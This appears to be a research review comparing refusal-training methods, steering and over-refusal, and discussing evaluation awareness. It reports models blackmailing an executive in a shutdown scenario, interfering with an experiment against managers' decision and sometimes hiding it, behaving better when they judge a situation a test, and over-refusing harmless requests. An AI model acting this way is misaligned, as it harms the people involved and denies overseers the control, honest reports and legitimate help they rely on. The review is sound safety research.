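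The main weakness of the comparison is the unequal amount of data. The documents contained 5.12 million tokens, about 27 times the 0.19 million in the sample answers used to train the other model. The early advantage may therefore come from the quantity of text as much as from its form.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose a low rank in the hope that an adapter with little capacity would have to learn a general attitude rather than memorise particular phrases. Cundy proposed a similar explanation for emergent misalignment. Brazilek and Tidmarsh didn't compare different ranks, but their models did generalise beyond animals. In a separate experiment, a model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and a significant difference remained after further fine-tuning.

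### Good conduct or good test-taking?

Most of these tests differ from the training in ways that help show whether a model has learned a disposition. Advising an engineer is very different from deciding whether to blackmail an executive, and a model that does both well has learned more than a stock reply. Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Kutasov and colleagues used in most of their experiments, also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have read about it during pretraining. But a model may still recognise that a situation is artificial. The blackmail scenario, for example, is rather contrived because it combines an executive's affair, an imminent shutdown and no honest way out.

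Recognition can make a large difference. Anthropic asked Claude to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real before acting. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. If s is the share of runs it calls a test, its overall blackmail rate is

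6.5% × s + 55% × (1 − s).

When s is one half, the rate is about 31%. If further training only made the model call every run a test, the rate would fall to 6.5%, even though the model would be just as ready to blackmail someone it believed to be real. A large improvement on such a test therefore doesn't show that the model's disposition has changed.

This kind of recognition could not explain a fall to 1%, because the rate can't go below 6.5% unless the model also behaves better in at least one of the two groups. But the figures come from a different model and a single scenario, and they depend on what the model said, which may not match what it recognised. Researchers could check more directly by asking trained models the same question and comparing behaviour only in runs the models call real. If misconduct fell in those runs too, better recognition would be a less likely explanation.

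Another check is to keep testing models in new situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did this with newer models, including Claude models that Anthropic had trained with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects on welfare grounds to an experiment on another model, but its managers decide to go ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. All four Claude models told the team what they had done, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

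These rates aren't a fair ranking of the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates do show that a model can score zero on the blackmail test and still override its operators elsewhere. The Claude models were open about what they had done, as one would hope from training that stresses honesty, but models from other developers also mostly disclosed their actions, so this openness may not come from Anthropic's methods.

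Suspecting a test did not reliably improve behaviour in this scenario either. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, and it hid its interference in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8. Claude models mentioned a possible evaluation in at most 2 of 20 runs each, though they may have suspected one more often than they mentioned it.

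## Three ways of training refusal, compared on the same models

Anthropic's researchers judged training on reasons mostly by how the models behaved. Nguyen and colleagues also studied its effects inside the model. They trained three base models to refuse using three methods, one of which included reasons, and measured how often each model refused, which components produced the refusals, and whether small interventions could correct them. They conclude that no method gives developers everything they would want, but their measurements support a narrower claim.

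### Three ways to teach a refusal

The simplest of the three methods is supervised fine-tuning on sample refusals and ordinary replies. In the version with reasons, the model learns to explain why a request is harmful or safe before replying. For both, Nguyen and colleagues used 4,000 safety-related requests from BeaverTails and 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a mixture that Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) had prepared for *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. Hu and colleagues got the reasons by showing GPT-4o each question with its finished answer and asking how the question led to the answer, so the explanations were written to justify existing answers.

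The third method, ORPO, is a form of preference training. For a request x with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it minimises

−log P(y⁺ | x) + λ × log(1 + 1/r),

where r is the odds of the preferred reply divided by the odds of the rejected one. (The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and ORPO uses an average probability per token.) The first term rewards imitation, and the second shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred reply. If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so r is 6 and the logarithm is 0.15. If the replies are equally likely, it is 0.69.

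Nguyen and colleagues trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with each method. They tested the models on StrongREJECT and on 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and measured over-refusal on XSTest. The StrongREJECT test used 60 prompts for each of seven kinds of request, from plain questions to role play and simple ciphers. All figures in the table are percentages.

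| Model and training | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 65.5 | 55.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, refusals | 34.3 | 47.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama, refusals with reasons | 6.7 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama, preferences | 1.2 | 21.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, untrained | 72.1 | 59.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, refusals | 31.0 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, refusals with reasons | 7.9 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
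| Gemma, preferences | 0.0 | 3.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, untrained | 33.3 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, refusals | 7.4 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, refusals with reasons | 4.3 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, preferences | 3.8 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

All three methods made the models safer. They also made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests, except for Gemma trained on reasons. Imitating refusals without reasons caused the most over-refusal in all three models, yet gave the weakest protection on StrongREJECT. Preference training protected best, and in Llama it also caused the least over-refusal.

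Reasons helped far less on WildJailbreak than on StrongREJECT. One prompt, for example, asked Llama for social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined the crowd on January 6. The model reasoned that the request was for creative and persuasive writing, wrongly judged it safe and wrote the posts.

### Finding the parts that produce a refusal

To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues ran each model on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They let the model process the harmful prompt, but at one layer they replaced its activations with those from the harmless prompt. If the model then stopped leaning towards refusal, that layer must carry something the refusal depends on. They measured the effect as

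(L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful),

where L is the model's score for its likeliest refusal token minus its score for its likeliest compliant one. Suppose L is 4 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one. If replacing one layer's activations brings it down to −1, the effect is −5/−10 = 0.5, so that layer accounts for half of the difference.

After finding the five layers with the largest effects, they repeated the replacement on those layers' attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the activations at each word separately. A positive effect means a component promotes refusal, and a negative effect means it suppresses refusal.

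In Llama trained to imitate refusals, the strongest component was an attention head with an effect of −0.33. Training on reasons weakened that head's effect to −0.20 and made one MLP block dominant, with an effect of +0.90. Preference training spread the effects over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, imitation and preference training both gave similar effects across all the components examined, whereas training on reasons made a few MLP blocks stand out. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the strongest effects under all three methods.

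### What training on reasons changed

Training on reasons had the most consistent effect on the refusal direction. In all three models, imitation and preference training produced directions more like each other than like the one from training on reasons. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle layers after imitation or preference training, but grew gradually through the network after training on reasons.

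These differences don't show that the models reason their way to a decision. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary refusals hardly depend on reasoning. They switched off the attention heads in Llama 2's early layers that best distinguished correct from incorrect answers to common-sense questions. The model's accuracy on such questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but the share of its replies to the safety prompts that were safe fell only from 100% to 99.6%.

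In models that write out their reasoning, the choice to refuse or comply may also be largely settled before the reasoning begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on four open models' activations at the first reasoning token. The classifier predicted with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance in a minority of cases, and 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final answer.

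Reasons in the training data could still help by improving the judgement a model makes before it writes anything. That would fit the fall in over-refusal, since the examples explain why harmless requests are safe as well as why harmful ones are not. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. They could have done so by, for example, stopping their models from writing the reasons and measuring refusals again.

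### Correcting the models by steering

Nguyen and colleagues tested correctability by adding a multiple of the refusal direction to the activations in about five layers. They compared the layers where the direction was largest with the layers where replacing activations most affected refusals. The two sets were the same in the Qwen model trained on reasons. The table gives results at the strongest setting on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and 200 general-knowledge questions from MMLU.

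| Model and training | Layers steered | Attack success (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, refusals | Largest direction | 43.2 → 35.2 | 52.5 → 53.0 |
| Gemma, refusals with reasons | Largest direction | 36.0 → 17.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| Qwen, refusals | Largest direction | 32.8 → 5.6 | 59.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen, refusals | Largest effect | 31.2 → 20.4 | 58.5 → 59.0 |
| Qwen, preferences | Largest direction | 16.4 → 7.6 | 49.5 → 34.0 |
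| Qwen, preferences | Largest effect | 18.8 → 8.4 | 57.0 → 56.5 |
| Qwen, refusals with reasons | Both | 32.4 → 30.8 | 64.5 → 59.0 |

Steering worked well on the Gemma model trained on reasons but did almost nothing for the Qwen model trained the same way, so training on reasons doesn't reliably make refusal easier to correct. Qwen's loss of general ability was avoidable. At half the strongest setting, steering the Qwen model trained to imitate refusals cut attack success to 15.6% and left its MMLU score at 59.5%.

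Llama was much more fragile. At the same half strength, its MMLU score fell from 35.5% to zero after imitation training, from 31.5% to 4.0% after training on reasons, and from 28.5% to zero after preference training. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the models had stopped producing usable answers.

These tests did not measure over-refusal when steering towards refusal, so the gains could come from a lower threshold for refusing rather than better judgement. Nguyen and colleagues did measure it when steering away from refusal. In Gemma trained on preferences, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, while attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0% and the MMLU score stayed at 45%. In Qwen trained to imitate refusals, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

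Steering a single attention head was much less useful. In Gemma trained on preferences, it slightly increased the over-refusal it should have reduced, from 30.8% to 33.2%. When steered, Llama trained to imitate refusals repeated the question or wrote one word over and over. But it already repeated the question at a steering strength of zero, which should have left the model unchanged, so this failure may reflect the steering software as much as the model.

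### The claimed trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues want refusal to have three properties. It should be spread over many components, so that disabling a few doesn't remove it. Steering a model towards safety should leave its general ability intact. Developers should be able to correct the behaviour through small, local interventions. No method achieves all three, which they call an alignment trilemma. By these criteria, the results vary with the base model at least as much as with the method.

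| Training | Spread over components | Ability kept under steering | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | In Gemma | In Gemma, and in Qwen at some layers | Partly in Gemma and Qwen, but not through one head |
| Refusals with reasons | In none of the models | In Gemma, and mostly in Qwen | In Gemma; single heads not tested |
| Preferences | In Gemma, and partly in Llama | In Gemma, and in Qwen at some layers | Partly in Gemma and Qwen, but not through one head in Gemma |

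Imitation failed most clearly in Llama, where refusal depended heavily on one attention head and steering destroyed the model's general ability. Training on reasons failed to spread refusal across the model, since a few MLP blocks dominated. Nguyen and colleagues instead fault it for the cost of generating the reasoning, which isn't one of their three properties.

The paper counts the 31.6% over-refusal of the preference-trained Gemma as a failure to separate safety from ability. Over-refusal is a serious practical problem, but it falls outside the paper's definition of that separation. The model did well by that definition, because its MMLU score hardly changed under steering. Its refusals were also spread over many components, and steering several layers removed about a third of its over-refusal. It fails the trilemma only if over-refusal counts as lost ability or if a correction must work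 through a single component.

Spreading refusal over many components almost unavoidably makes it harder to correct by changing a single one. If forty attention heads contribute equally to a refusal, changing one affects a fortieth of it. But all forty add their output to the same running total of activations, so a push along the refusal direction can counteract their combined effect. Refusal can therefore be spread over many components and still be correctable along one direction, which is an assumption behind the methods that compute small repairs to the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that directions estimated after supervised fine-tuning still steered refusal after all but one of the further training methods it tested, in four model families.

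### Is the trade-off in the methods or in the data?

Preference training used different data from the other two methods, although the comparison was meant to vary only the training method. ORPO needs a rejected reply for every request, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the 4,000 safety requests with the original BeaverTails collection, which gave 11,179 prompts. That is too few to include the 16,000 ordinary instructions in the other two sets. With the same batch size and three passes through the data, preference training also ran for fewer steps, about 260 against about 470. Its stronger protection could come partly from a larger share of safety data.

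The choice of harmless training examples can greatly change how often a model over-refuses. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to refuse a harmful request also learns to refuse the harmless parts of it. For instance, training it to refuse a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents may make it refuse to explain how to open one legally. To reduce this, they remove the harmful intent from each harmful request and train the model to answer what remains.

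They trained a Llama 3 model without built-in refusals on the same harmful requests, adding either about 22,000 Alpaca examples or 248 of these matched ones. The model refused 96% of a set of harmless requests written to mirror harmful ones when trained with Alpaca, and 56% when trained with the matched examples. Attack success on one harmful set was 1.4% with Alpaca and 8.0% with the matched examples, so the matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal with a small loss of protection. Nguyen and colleagues also used Alpaca for the ordinary instructions, so different harmless data might have improved their results too.

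Xue and colleagues also tested online reinforcement learning, which Nguyen and colleagues left out because the training data would change as the model learned and confound their comparison. Reinforcement learning with matched examples left refusals on the same harmless set at 18%, compared with 67% with Alpaca, and cut attack success on another harmful set from 84.6% to 9.7%. *SAVeR²* reports that reinforcement learning on safety reasoning raised one model's resistance to WildJailbreak from 84% to 100%. A trilemma among three offline methods therefore doesn't extend to the reinforcement learning that many developers use.

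Nguyen and colleagues also did not combine reasons with preference training, as Hu and colleagues had already done. Hu and colleagues' method compares replies and gives more weight to whichever part, the reasoning or the answer, accounts for more of the difference in harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success was 9.2% after training on refusals, 5.4% with reasons, and 0.8% with both reasons and preferences. MMLU scores were between 58% and 61%, compared with 38.7% for the base model. But Hu and colleagues did not cover over-refusal in their main tests or test whether small interventions could correct the resulting model.

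Results from three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters cannot establish that a trade-off is unavoidable. The Qwen model may not have been a pure base model, since the paper describes switching its built-in reasoning mode on for one method and off for the others. The measurements are also noisy, with an uncertainty of about seven points either way for a score near 50% on 200 questions. Before any steering, the preference-trained Qwen model scored 49.5% in one steering test and 57.0% in another.

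### Other evidence for and against

Ri and colleagues provide the strongest support for a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They applied six safety training methods to four reasoning models, and none of the 24 combinations lowered both attack success and over-refusal. One method, ThinkSafe, cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. The harmful prompts came from unusually hard tests, and the models had already been through extensive post-training, so there may have been fewer easy improvements left.

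Other results suggest that a better training method can reduce over-refusal and loss of ability. *PolicyAlign* (2026) trains a model to reproduce the replies it gives when shown a written safety policy. It reports no successful attacks on any of three models using one standard set of harmful requests, with less over-refusal than supervised fine-tuning and little loss of ability. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the order of training can also matter. Models lost much of their general ability when they learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to decline questions they couldn't answer, but not when the order was reversed.

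Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six methods for training a model on a harmless task without making it easier to attack. Two of them protected Llama-3.1-8B about equally well after the longest training on arithmetic problems. The attack success rate was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts. The model scored higher on arithmetic with inoculation prompting (73.5%) than with ORPO (60.0%). But with inoculation prompting it also increasingly endorsed manipulative and callous traits on a personality test, whereas ORPO produced no significant change.

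The most direct challenge to the trilemma comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. They randomly switched off half of the attention heads while training four chat models to refuse, so that refusal would not depend on a small group of heads. After this training, disabling the most important heads weakened refusals much more slowly. Attacks that had succeeded 38% to 100% of the time succeeded at most 2% of the time against three of the models and up to 21% against the fourth. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 points, and over-refusal changed by less than 2.5 points in either direction, although it was already above 50% in three of the models.

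Spreading refusal over more components therefore need not reduce ability much or increase over-refusal. Huang and colleagues did not test whether developers could still correct the models' refusal behavior with a small edit. Steering their models along the refusal direction and measuring both over-refusal and attack success would test all three properties on the same models.
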